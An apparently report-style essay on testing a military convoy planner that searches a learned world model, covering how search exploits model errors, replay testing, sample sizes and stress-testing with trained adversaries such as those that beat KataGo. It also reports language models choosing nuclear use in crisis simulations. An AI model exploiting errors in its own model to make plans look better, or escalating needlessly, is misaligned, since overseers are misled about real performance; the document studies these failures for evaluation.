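A planner does not have to be clever to pick an overrated plan. Suppose the convoy planner compares 1,000 plans that are all equally good, and the world model scores each with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors average zero, so the model is unbiased. But the planner returns the plan with the highest score, and the largest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero. The chosen plan therefore looks better than it is by

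3.24 × 0.05 = 0.16.

With 10 plans the expected overestimate is 0.08, with 100 it is 0.13, and with a million it is 0.24. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans but in direct proportion to the size of the model's errors, so halving those errors reduces it more than cutting the search from a million plans to a thousand. Real plans overlap, and two routes that share a road also share the model's errors about that road. A thousand similar plans therefore produce the overestimate expected from a smaller number of independent ones.

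Usually some plans really are better than others, and then the search gains something. Suppose the plans' true values also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The share of a plan's apparent lead over the average that is real is

(spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²],

which is one half here. The winner would appear to lead the average plan by 0.23. About 0.11 of that would be a real improvement, and the rest would be error. A staff that required an advantage of 0.10 and took the imagined scores at face value would often replace its plan for a gain much smaller than that.

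Part of the error may come from playing too few imagined games. If the planner scores each plan on 100 games and the true chance of arrival is about a half, the score has a standard deviation of 0.05 from chance alone. Developers can remove this part of the error by scoring the highest-scoring plan again on new imagined games, and 10,000 games take only 17 minutes. Any remaining overestimate comes from the world model itself, so playing more imagined games won't reduce it.

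### How to run the replays

The testers first freeze the planner and the world model, including settings such as how long the planner searches, because a longer search can return a different plan. They draw starting positions that the developers have not used, within the limits of the intended-use statement. For each position, they record the planner's proposed plan and its imagined value. They also need plans to compare it with, such as the staff plan, the planner's second choice, and a few simple plans that the world model rates poorly. They then play every plan in the trusted simulator from the same starting positions.

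If the planner will issue new orders as the situation changes, it has to do so in the replay as well. A fixed list of orders is the right test only if the convoy will follow one. Some robotics studies replay fixed actions even though the policy will choose its own in use. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded actions inside their world model and found a correlation of 0.87 with real success over five tasks. Because the actions were fixed, a wrong prediction could not lead the policy to choose a different next action, as it could in use.

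For the first version of the invented convoy planner, the testers might play each plan once from each of 200 starting positions, which would take a week on one machine.

| Plan (invented example) | Imagined value | Replayed value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, first choice | 0.92 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| Version 1, second choice | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Staff plan | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| Northern road | 0.78 | 0.77 | +0.01 |
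| Shortest road | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 |

The world model is accurate about the three plans people wrote but badly wrong about the two the planner found. The average gap over all five plans, 0.06, would hide this difference.

Testers should also report how well the two columns agree on the order of the plans. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)],

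where n is the number of plans and d is the difference between a plan's rank in one column and its rank in the other. A score of 1 means that the order is identical and −1 that it is fully reversed. The first choice falls from first to fourth, the staff plan rises from third to first, and the northern road rises from fourth to third. The squared differences add up to 14, which gives ρ = 0.30.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns is 0.70, but it falls to −0.26 without the shortest road, which is bad in both columns and which nobody would choose. A developer can always raise a correlation by adding a few hopeless plans, so testers should focus mainly on the order among the plans that might be used.

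The most useful part of the report is the list of every pair of plans that the world model ranks in the wrong order. Four of the ten pairs here are on it, and the worst is the planner's first choice against the staff plan. The world model puts the planner's choice ahead by 0.06, but in the simulator it is behind by 0.13. The reversal between the second choice and the staff plan is less certain, because a difference of 0.04 in the simulator could easily be luck with 200 games per plan.

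An average imagined lead of 0.06 is below the 0.10 that the staff require before they change plans, so their rule gives them some protection. But the planner proposes a plan for each starting position, and from some positions its imagined lead will be above 0.10. The system would change what the convoy does only in those cases, and the selection effect is also strongest there, so the testers should report them separately.

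### Replaying only the best few plans

*SCEPTER* (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency), a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, uses fast models to search for unexpected courses of action in battles with up to 10,000 simulated participants, at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time. The fast models are simplified versions of trusted ones, made for example by letting only nearby units affect one another. The programme plans to check a few of the best courses of action in slower, more detailed trusted simulators and have people review them. DARPA does not describe the fast models as learned networks, but a search can exploit a simplification as easily as a prediction error.

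This arrangement makes it much less likely that anyone will adopt a plan that works only in the fast model. It does little for good plans that the fast model underrates, because nobody replays them. In the example with equal spreads of true values and errors, the best of the 1,000 plans would be among the five highest scorers only about a third of the time. The staff would still get a good plan, but they would not know whether they had missed a better one.

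The top few plans may also all depend on the same mistake. If the world model wrongly predicts that the riverbed is safe, the five best plans could all use it, and all five would fail in the simulator. The testers would learn that the model is wrong about the riverbed, but nothing about how well it ranks the other 995 plans. They can avoid this by requiring the top plans to use different routes and by adding perhaps 15 plans drawn at random from the whole list.

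When testers pick the plan with the best replay score, that score slightly overstates how good the plan is, as it does when they pick the best of several model versions. If 20 equally good plans each have a true arrival rate of 0.84 and are replayed 200 times, the highest measured rate will be about 0.05 too high. The testers should replay the winning plan from new starting positions and report only the new score.

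DARPA notes that people can review only a small number of courses of action, and the programme is developing ways to measure their quality automatically. A reviewer might spot that a route floods in spring, which would not show up in a simulator that leaves out flooding. But a reviewer cannot tell from reading a plan whether its probability of arrival is 0.71 or 0.84, and may reject a sound plan because it looks strange.

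DISCORD, DARPA's programme for software that learns during use, would need a further precaution, because replays test only the version of the model that the testers froze. If the model keeps learning during an operation, by the third day the planner is relying on a version that nobody has tested in replays. One answer is to save each updated version and run a standard set of replays on it before the planner may use it. The convoy staff could not do this themselves with one hour and one computer.

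### What robotics studies have found

Robotics researchers have a similar need, because runs on a real robot are slow and need supervision. Several groups have measured how well success rates inside a world model match those in a hand-built simulator or on a real robot. Their tasks involve one robot arm and no enemy, so the kinds of error they found are more likely to carry over to wargames than the size of those errors.

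Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested OpenVLA, a policy that had produced some of the world model's training data. On one group of tasks, it succeeded 91% of the time in the LIBERO simulator but only 69% in the world model, and its success rate was also lower in the world model on the other three groups. The researchers then added random noise to the policy's actions, which took the robot into situations that were rare in the training data. With a little noise, the policy succeeded 9% of the time in the simulator and 50% in the world model.

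The paper concludes that the world model preserves the ranking of policies, but it checks this only among the noisy versions and, separately, among the groups of tasks for the original policy. The ranking reverses when the original is compared with its noisy version. Averaged over the four groups, the original succeeded 67% of the time in the simulator and 42% in the world model. The noisy version succeeded 50% of the time in the world model, although it did far worse than the original in the simulator. The 50% has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance. Still, a model that underrates familiar actions and overrates unfamiliar ones is especially bad for planning, because both errors push the planner away from actions the data support.

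Speeding up a world model can also change how it ranks policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) ran three robot policies inside five world models on 17 tasks and compared the results with real success rates. These models produce each image by refining noise over several steps, and they run faster with fewer steps. With ten steps, the correlations with real success rates ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. With two steps, they fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 for the three models trained in the standard way, which now ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. The other two models kept the right order. For any single policy, the three failing models still predicted which tasks it would do well on about as well as before. A test with only one policy would therefore have missed the problem, as would a test at ten steps if the planner later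 used two.

A high correlation does not mean that the imagined scores are right, because adding the same amount to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. *Beckmann World Models* (Lee, Agarwal and Suh, 2026) gives an example from a task in which a robot pushes a block onto a target and is scored from 0 to 1 by how much the two overlap. Over seven policies, the correlation with the simulator was 0.928 for the paper's model and 0.926 for an earlier model, DriftWorld, but the average error was 0.010 for the paper's model and 0.020 for DriftWorld. A difference like that matters to the convoy staff because of their 0.10 margin.

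Davies and colleagues reported the closest agreement between a world model and the simulator. Their model put eight policies in the same order as the simulator, and no estimate was off by more than 7 percentage points. The policies were easy to tell apart, with success rates from 29% to 85%. The comparison model in the same experiment had a correlation of 0.91 and could separate good policies from poor ones, but it underrated the three best by 12 to 18 points and could not identify the best one. The true success rates of those three were 79%, 82% and 85%, and the model estimated 67%, 69% and 67%.

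The table gives the size of each study.

| Study | Policies | Runs for each policy | Agreement | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | One, plus three noisy versions | 32 for each of four groups of tasks (original policy) | Right order within each set | Familiar actions too low, noisy ones too high |
| Yin and colleagues | 18 | 20 real, 50 imagined | Correlation 0.88 | Other models often predicted false successes |
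| Davies and colleagues | 8 | 300 in each environment | Correlation 0.99 | Comparison model too low for the best policies |
| Lee and colleagues | 7 | 300 in each environment | Correlation 0.93 | Similar correlations, twofold difference in error |
| Scardecchia and Yang | 3 | 170 starting images, three imagined runs each | Correlation 0.15 to 0.67 | Some models reversed two policies |

With 20 real runs, a success rate near one half has a 95% margin of about 22 percentage points either way, so some of the scatter in Yin and colleagues' comparison must come from the real trials and not from the world model. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 324,000 simulated rollouts, but that figure overstates the study's size, because each rollout was a short segment and a complete episode took 20 to 30 of them. The total is about 11,000 to 16,000 episodes, which still makes it by far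 the largest study of this kind. It found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long period mattered more than realistic images.

The scoring can add errors too. Most of these studies use another network to classify the robot's attempt in the generated video as a success or a failure. Scardecchia and Yang checked theirs against 48 real episodes that people had labelled, and it mislabelled six failures as successes. The convoy testers avoid this problem in the simulator, which records whether the convoy arrived, but the world model's reward predictor could make the same kind of mistake.

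World models overestimate some values and underestimate others, sometimes within a single study, so testers cannot correct an imagined value by subtracting a fixed amount. They have to measure the gap for the planner they are testing. The published correlations may also overstate how accurately a world model would rate the convoy planner's proposals. Nearly all the policies in the table learned from demonstrations and were not chosen for scoring well in the world model under test. The convoy planner proposes the plans that score highest when it searches its world model, and those are the plans the model is most likely to have overrated. Davies and colleagues' short training run is the closest of these experiments to the convoy's situation, but it followed only one policy.

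Agreement on values also does not guarantee better decisions. When Lee and colleagues used their model to choose between proposed actions, they scored 0.721 in the actual task, compared with 0.709 using DriftWorld. That difference could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues' *World-In-World* benchmark judges world models by whether they help an agent finish its task. The best model raised success at handling objects only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four extra successes in 200 episodes. World models helped more with finding a place from a photograph, where the best one raised success from 35% to 47%. The gain in handling objects was also much larger with a weaker starting policy, from 24% to 45%. The convoy planner has to improve on a staff plan that already gets through 84% of the time, which leaves little room for a gain.

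### How many replays are enough

The number of replays depends on the smallest difference that the testers need to detect. For two arrival rates p₁ and p₂, the number of games for each plan is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the staff plan has an arrival rate of 0.84 and another plan has a rate of 0.74, the testers need 256 games for each plan to detect the difference. That takes three and a half days on one machine, or about an hour on a hundred. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 940 games per plan, and detecting an improvement from 0.84 to 0.87 takes about 2,160.

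With only 200 games per plan, the testers fell short of 256, but the difference in the convoy example was 0.13. Treating the two sets of games as unrelated gives a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.21, which excludes zero. Because both plans started from the same 200 positions, the testers can narrow the interval by comparing the results position by position. For example, the convoy might have arrived under both plans from 130 positions, under neither from 20, under only the staff plan from 38, and under only version 1's plan from 12. The 150 positions where the plans had the same result don't show which plan is better. With these counts, the interval for the difference narrows to 0.06 to 0.20.

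That is a modest improvement, because the outcomes of the two plans had a correlation of only about 0.3. Using the same random draws for both plans may raise the correlation, but it will not help much if the plans soon diverge, because the same random number might then decide a detection in one game and a breakdown in the other. Matching the games also helps the developers look for errors in the model, because they can start with the 38 games that only the staff plan survived. If version 1 had sent the convoy down the riverbed in 31 of them, that would be a clear case of model exploitation in a place that the log hardly covers.

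### Making replays go further with imagined games

Imagined games are almost free, and testers can use them to reduce the number of replays even if the world model is biased. Suppose the testers have 20,000 possible starting positions and replay a random 200. They also play imagined games from all 20,000. If the world model gives an average of 0.93 on the 200 and 0.90 on the full set, the testers happened to draw slightly easy positions, and they should lower the replayed score to allow for that:

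corrected value = replayed average − w × (imagined average on the replayed positions − imagined average on all positions).

The world model affects the adjusted score only through the difference between two of its own averages, so if it overrates every position by 0.15, that error cancels. The weight w depends on how closely imagined and replayed results correlate across positions. If their correlation is 0.8 and the two sets of results are equally spread out, w is 0.8, and the testers lower the replayed score by 0.024.

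When the testers have many more imagined positions than replays, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between a position's imagined and replayed results. The replays are then worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones. With a correlation of 0.8, 200 replays are worth 200 / 0.36, or about 556. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 267, and with 0.3 only 220.

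A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for the convoy. Each replay ends in either arrival or loss, and if luck during the crossing decides much of the outcome, even a perfect world model couldn't reliably predict it from the starting position. Published reductions in trials are also smaller than a correlation of 0.8 would give. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela and colleagues used the same idea to combine a few trials on a real robot with many in a simulator. They needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials, about what the formula gives for a correlation between 0.45 and 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the convoy's 12 exercise runs would be only as informative as 16.

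The method also helps least where the world model is wrong, which is where the testers need it most. If the model rates every riverbed crossing as safe, its scores do not vary with the dangers there, so the testers cannot use them to distinguish easy starting positions from hard ones. The testers should measure the correlation on the planner's own proposals, not on the staff plan, where the model was accurate.

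### The second version of the convoy planner

In the invented example, after version 1 fails, the developers add its replays to the log, along with 2,000 new simulator games in which version 1 gives the orders. Those games take two weeks on one machine or three and a half hours on a hundred, and they contain far more riverbed crossings than the original log. The developers retrain the world model on the larger log, then retrain the planner inside the retrained model. Dreamer routinely repeats this cycle.

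The 200 starting positions from the first test are now part of the training data, so the testers draw 1,000 new ones. Version 2's plans have an imagined value of 0.90 and a replayed value of 0.87, so the gap has shrunk from 0.21 to 0.03. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about 0.01 to just under 0.05, so version 2 passes an equivalence test that uses the tolerance of 0.05 as its margin. With 200 replays and the same scores, it would have failed because the interval would have extended to 0.07.

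If the staff plan again arrives from 84% of the same positions, version 2 gains 0.03 over it. With the two plans' results matched by position, as before, the 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 0.06. The planner is probably a little better on average, but by much less than the 0.10 that the staff asked for. It could still be worth having if it does much better than the staff plan from some positions and about the same from the rest. If the imagined advantage reaches 0.10 from a quarter of the positions, the testers have 250 replays of each plan that bear directly on the staff's rule, just under the 256 they need.

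Retraining removed the error that version 1 had found, but version 2 searched a different world model that had different errors. If the developers retrain again, the testers have to replay the new planner's plans from new positions, even if every prediction score has improved.

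## Testing against an opponent that adapts

Every score for version 2 so far comes from games against one scripted patrol. A real patrol may change its tactics after seeing how convoys move. In most of the robotics experiments, the objects on the table behave the same way whatever the robot has learned. A wargame's world model also learns the enemy's habits, so its predictions can be wrong against a new opponent even when the trucks, roads and weapons are the same.

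### The enemy's decisions inside the world model

Let b be the order that the patrol's commander gives, and ρ(b | s) the probability of that order in state s. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the rule for what happens next once both sides have given their orders. The simulator's rule for the convoy combines the two:

P(s′ | s, a) = the sum over enemy orders b of ρ(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b).

Suppose the scripted patrol watches the northern road 80% of the time and the southern road 20%. It spots a convoy on the southern road with probability 0.1 when watching the northern road and 0.6 when watching the southern one, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The convoy's log records only the convoy's own orders, so its world model learns this overall chance. If a new commander reverses the percentages, the chance rises to 0.50. A world model that had learned the old figure perfectly would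 then be wrong by 0.30, more than 200 times the tolerance of 0.0013 per step.

Developers can reduce this problem by logging the enemy's orders too and training the model to predict T. They can then test a different enemy without retraining the model. Smith and Wellman (2024), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, built models of this kind and found that they still depended heavily on who had played the logged games. They trained seven world models on Harvest, a video game in which two players pick apples in a shared orchard. Each model learned from a million steps of play by a different combination of policies drawn from three, two skilled and one that moved at random. They then tested every model on 16 pairings, some including a skilled policy that no model had seen.

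Models trained on a single skilled policy had average prediction losses of 4.25 and 5.33. Training on both skilled policies reduced the loss to 3.76, and adding a random policy reduced it to 1.45. However, accuracy fell from 83% for the model trained on the two skilled policies to 68% for the model trained on all three. Random play exposes a model to unusual situations, but it also fills the log with situations that competent players rarely reach.

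A capable opponent can also steer the game towards situations that the log hardly covers. If the patrol blocks both roads, the convoy has to leave them, and only 0.1% of the log's records come from the riverbed. The patrol's commander can discover this tactic by trial and error, without knowing anything about the world model, if they notice which moves make convoys behave badly.

### Best response and exploitability

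Write V_sim(π, ρ) for the convoy's chance of arrival when the convoy follows policy π and the enemy follows ρ. The enemy's *best response* to π is whichever ρ makes that chance lowest. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines a strategy's *exploitability* as the amount a best-responding opponent wins beyond what it would win if both sides played perfectly. For the convoy, this is

exploitability(π) = v* − the minimum over ρ of V_sim(π, ρ),

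where v* is the chance of arrival under perfect play by both sides.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock is fully exploitable, because an opponent who notices can win every game. Choosing each option a third of the time has zero exploitability, but it only breaks even on average against an opponent who always chooses scissors, whom the rock player would beat every time. Like the rock player, a planner trained only against a scripted patrol scores well by exploiting the script's habits, which can leave it vulnerable to an enemy with different habits. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for measuring exploitability instead of results against fixed opponents.

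That paper computes best responses exactly, which is possible only in small games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) likewise uses exact solutions of Connect Four and Chomp to show that an agent with a high win rate can still fall short of perfect play. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a wargame with continuous positions has infinitely many, so testers of larger games have to train an opponent and measure how much worse the planner does against it. A true best response would hurt the planner at least as much, so the measured loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Since nobody knows v* for the convoy game, the testers can report how far the trained opponent lowers the arrival rate from its value against the scripted patrol.

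*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied this method to Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers froze Solly at several points in training and trained new opponents against each frozen version, with a separate opponent for each seat at the table. The opponents won about 1.0 units a round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the opponents may also have missed weaknesses that were harder to find.

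Training an opponent takes a lot of compute, so testers may want to search first for situations that the planner handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for game settings in which a given agent plays badly. MADRID itself needs no training. The convoy testers could search over the patrol's starting positions in a similar way, then run their training games from the positions where crossings tend to fail.

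### Training an enemy for the convoy

In the invented example, the testers freeze version 2 and replace the patrol's script with a policy that learns. The patrol keeps the same forces, speeds and sensors, because otherwise the test would measure a stronger enemy instead of a better-adapted one. The new policy starts from the scripted behaviour and gets a point whenever it destroys the convoy. It plays 20,000 games against version 2 in the trusted simulator, which take about a day and a half on a hundred machines. (An opponent trained in the world model could learn to exploit the model's errors, just as the planner did.)

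The testers repeat the training five times, choose the most damaging opponent and score it on 1,000 new games. They then train opponents against the staff plan, using the same number of games. Finally, they play each chosen opponent against the other plan.

| Plan (invented example) | Scripted patrol | Opponent trained against version 2 | Opponent trained against the staff plan |
|---|---|---|---|
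| Version 2 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Staff plan | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Version 2's arrival rate falls from 0.87 against the scripted patrol to 0.52 against an opponent trained to beat it, so its loss against a best response is at least 0.35, give or take 0.04 for sampling error. The staff plan's rate falls from 0.84 to 0.66 against its own trained opponent, a loss of at least 0.18. Version 2 therefore goes from leading by 0.03 to trailing by 0.14. Training both opponents for the same number of games makes the comparison fairer, but the staff plan could still have a worse weakness that the training missed.

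The opponent that does so much damage to version 2 hardly affects the staff plan, which still arrives 80% of the time. The opponent must therefore be exploiting something particular to version 2, rather than patrolling better in general. The developers can watch the lost games to find out what it is. For example, version 2 might always halt in the same wood.

How much this matters depends on how likely the enemy is to learn the convoy's habits. Suppose the enemy has probability q of having adapted to whichever plan the convoy uses, and otherwise follows the script. The convoy then arrives with probability 0.87 − 0.35q under Version 2 and 0.84 − 0.18q under the staff plan, so Version 2 is better only if q is below about 0.18. It may be that low for an enemy seeing its first convoy, but it is probably higher for one that watches a crossing every week or has obtained a copy of the planner.

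Developers can also train a planner against a mixture of scripted and adaptive enemies. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* describes the *restricted Nash response*, a 2007 method in which the opponent follows a fixed script with probability p and plays freely otherwise. The planner learns to exploit the script when p is close to 1 and prepares only for the worst case when p is 0.

The testers also have to choose the opponent's goal carefully. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) trained adversaries in a coin-collecting game where the players' interests were not completely opposed. An adversary rewarded only for lowering its partner's score collected no coins, which reduced every partner's score to zero and revealed nothing about their weaknesses. Similarly, a patrol rewarded only for destroying the convoy might abandon the village it is supposed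 to hold. The testers can deduct points from the opponent for things a real enemy would want to avoid, and report results with and without those deductions.

### Trained adversaries in Go

The best evidence that this test finds weaknesses other tests miss comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. The researchers trained an adversary in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would play, as anyone with a copy of the program could, but it had no access to the network's weights.

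The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary. This one exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo lets the opponent surround and capture a large ring-shaped group of its stones. A tester who stopped after fixing the first weakness would have missed the more serious one.

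Both adversaries play Go badly and lose to human amateurs. The ring attack also works against several other superhuman programs, and human experts can learn to use it without computer help. KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so the failure cannot come from an error in a learned world model. A convoy planner with a perfect world model could have the same kind of weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in place: KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type made it vulnerable. The table gives the results against adversaries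 trained to beat each program. One figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Go program | Search per move (positions) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | 65,536 | 27% |
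| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is superhuman even when it searches only 64 positions per move, so in ordinary play the KataGo versions in the table were far stronger than people. The vision-transformer program was weaker, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reaches the level of top human players when it searches 32,768 positions per move. The rows are not evidence of a trend over time, because the adversaries differed and some trained for longer than others.

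The defences worked well against the attacks they were built for. After training on examples of the original adversary's attack, KataGo never lost to that adversary. Further training of the adversary raised its win rate from 0% to as much as 92%, using 8% of the computing that the defence had used. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one. If the convoy's developers retrain version 2 against the opponent that beat it, the testers therefore need to train new opponents, because the old one can only confirm that a known weakness has gone.

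These appear to be the latest published attack tests on KataGo, so nobody has shown publicly that the 2026 versions can withstand a new adversary. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 match after months of studying it, but he had a two-stone head start in each game. Shin was not confident he could repeat the result. KataGo remains well ahead of people in even games, but neither that lead nor Shin's win shows much about how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

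### Adaptive opponents in combat simulations

The closest published wargame example is *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a British study of a tool called Red Force Response. Chance, Pender and colleagues trained the enemy side, Red, to find plans that would do the most damage to Blue. In an air scenario, Red won 27% of games with a hand-written plan and 91% after 17,587 training games, so testing Blue's forces only against the hand-written plan would have understated how often they could lose. Training and scoring took 16 hours on one cloud machine, in a simulator that leaves out factors such as fuel and fatigue.

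A second scenario, in which Blue attacked a stretch of coast, shows how much a lower bound depends on the training method. The researchers trained Red in three ways against the same fixed Blue plan. The first version earned points for moving, attacking and winning. The second earned points for curiosity, that is, for reaching situations that a prediction network had failed to predict. The third earned points for both and won 85% of its 500 test games, 18% better than the first version and 14% better than the second. A tester who had used only the first reward would have reported a smaller weakness in the same plan.

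*IFPV* tests fixed plans against an enemy that has its own world model. Language models wrote plans for an air strike in a two-dimensional simulator, and the plans faced three kinds of air defence. The first followed a script, the second was controlled by the language model GLM-5, and the third used a world model trained on games from the simulator. The table gives the percentage of games in which the plans succeeded.

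| Author of the plans | Difficulty | Scripted enemy | Language-model enemy | World-model enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 7 | 67 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4 | 33 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 59 | 100 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 55 | 73 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53 | 53 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65 | 100 | 53 |
| GLM-5 | Easy | 28 | not tested | 27 |
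| GLM-5 | Difficult | 0 | not tested | 0 |

The world-model enemy was a harder test than the script in seven of the eight rows and equal in the last, where every plan already failed. The average failure rate rose modestly, from 66.2% to 71.5%, a relative increase of 8%, although the paper's abstract gives 31.8%. The language-model enemy was never harder than the script and usually much easier. Its percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 games or fewer per row, but some of the differences are so large that luck probably doesn't explain them.

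A poorly trained world model can also make the enemy less dangerous. In a separate comparison of seven plans, the average success rate was 71% against an enemy without a world model and 70% against an enemy with an ordinarily trained one. It fell to 60% only when the training gave extra weight to high-value units. One plan succeeded 62% of the time against the enemy without a model and 90% against the enemy with the ordinary one, possibly because decoys misled that model. If the testers give the convoy's enemy a world model, they should check that this enemy does more damage than the scripted one.

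The *IFPV* enemy also falls well short of a best response. It chooses the action to which its model assigns the highest probability in the current situation, even if another action would do more damage to the plan. The results show that the plans do worse against an enemy that reacts, but they are little evidence of how the plans would do against an enemy trained to defeat them.

*Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied Dreamer to simulated one-on-one air combat. The agent practised against a population of other agents that were also learning. As they improved, the behaviour the world model had to predict kept changing, which the paper calls a significant challenge for learning a stable model. The planner therefore learned from games played in the simulator as well as games imagined by the world model, which limited the effect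 of the model's errors.

The paper reports good results against unfamiliar opponents and rapid improvement with further training against a new one. The second result measures how fast the agent adapts to an opponent, but the convoy testers need to know how well their frozen planner performs against an enemy that keeps learning. An agent like this could still be useful to them as the enemy.

### Learning a set of strategies together with the model

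One remedy is to train the planner against many enemies from the start. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) keeps a list of strategies for each side and a table of how each strategy performs against each of the other side's. It uses the table to work out the best mixture of strategies for each side. For each side, it then trains a new best response to the other side's mixture, adds it to that side's list and repeats the process.

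The convoy table is enough for one round. If the staff chose version 2 at random for 39% of crossings and their own plan for the other 61%, the convoy would arrive about 69% of the time against either trained opponent. That is better than the 66% or 52% they could count on from either plan alone, because the enemy has to prepare for both plans. But the 69% rate holds only against these two opponents, so the next step would be to train a new one against the mixture.

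PSRO needs many games because it trains every new strategy from scratch. Smith and Wellman's version, Dyna-PSRO, also trains a world model on those games and uses it to learn new strategies faster. They measured *regret*, how much the players could gain by switching to another strategy. On Harvest, Dyna-PSRO reached zero regret after 3.2 million experiences, each a short stretch of play. Ordinary PSRO still had a regret of at least 5.45 after 20 million. Dyna-PSRO also did better on an image-based version of Harvest and on a game based on rock-paper-scissors. These tests measured regret only against strategies that one of the two methods had found, so it is a lower bound too.

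Smith and Wellman still played the real game to fill in the table of scores. When they estimated the scores inside the world model, errors built up over the rollouts and the results were "quite inaccurate". This supports training and scoring the convoy's opponents in the trusted simulator. The world model could still reduce the amount of simulator play needed. In one Harvest experiment, a policy that practised first in the model and then in the real game scored 31, compared with 23 for one that had the same amount of real play but no practice in the model.

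### Can AI stand in for a human enemy?

All of these opponents are programs, and many wargamers doubt that programs can replace people. The dispute is mostly about language models, which can play a human role without training in the particular game.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis in which language models played two nuclear-armed states. In the first, both sides set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one of the states, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis ended without war or nuclear demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations.

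Some analysts blame such escalation on the amount of writing about deterrence and coercion in the models' training data. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives in the game may matter more, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their set-up also differed from Payne's, because their players began without set goals and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. Their results suggest that one sentence in the instructions may change how the enemy behaves, so testers who use a language model as the enemy should record its instructions exactly and try several versions.

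In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that better instructions would solve the problem. Cohen's main concern is matrix games, in which players argue about what their moves would achieve. People bring grudges and preferences, forget things, and care about survival, while a language model generates the best answer it can to its task. Cohen also argues that professional wargames are more for studying how people reach decisions than for finding out who wins. A language model that plays well could therefore still give a wrong picture of how a real government would behave.

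Chance and colleagues accept that a real Red commander might refuse the risks their trained Red took, but argue that Blue should prepare for those tactics anyway. If a trained opponent beats version 2, the plan has a weakness, even if no real commander would fight the way the program does. The Go results support this, because human experts could copy an attack that a program had discovered.

Cohen's objection is much stronger when the testers want to know how often the convoy would get through against real people. Neither the 0.52 nor the 0.87, which applies to an enemy that follows a script, is a forecast of that rate. A stand-in's failure to beat a plan is also weak evidence that the plan is sound. In *IFPV*, some plans succeeded ten times as often against GLM-5 as against a simple script.

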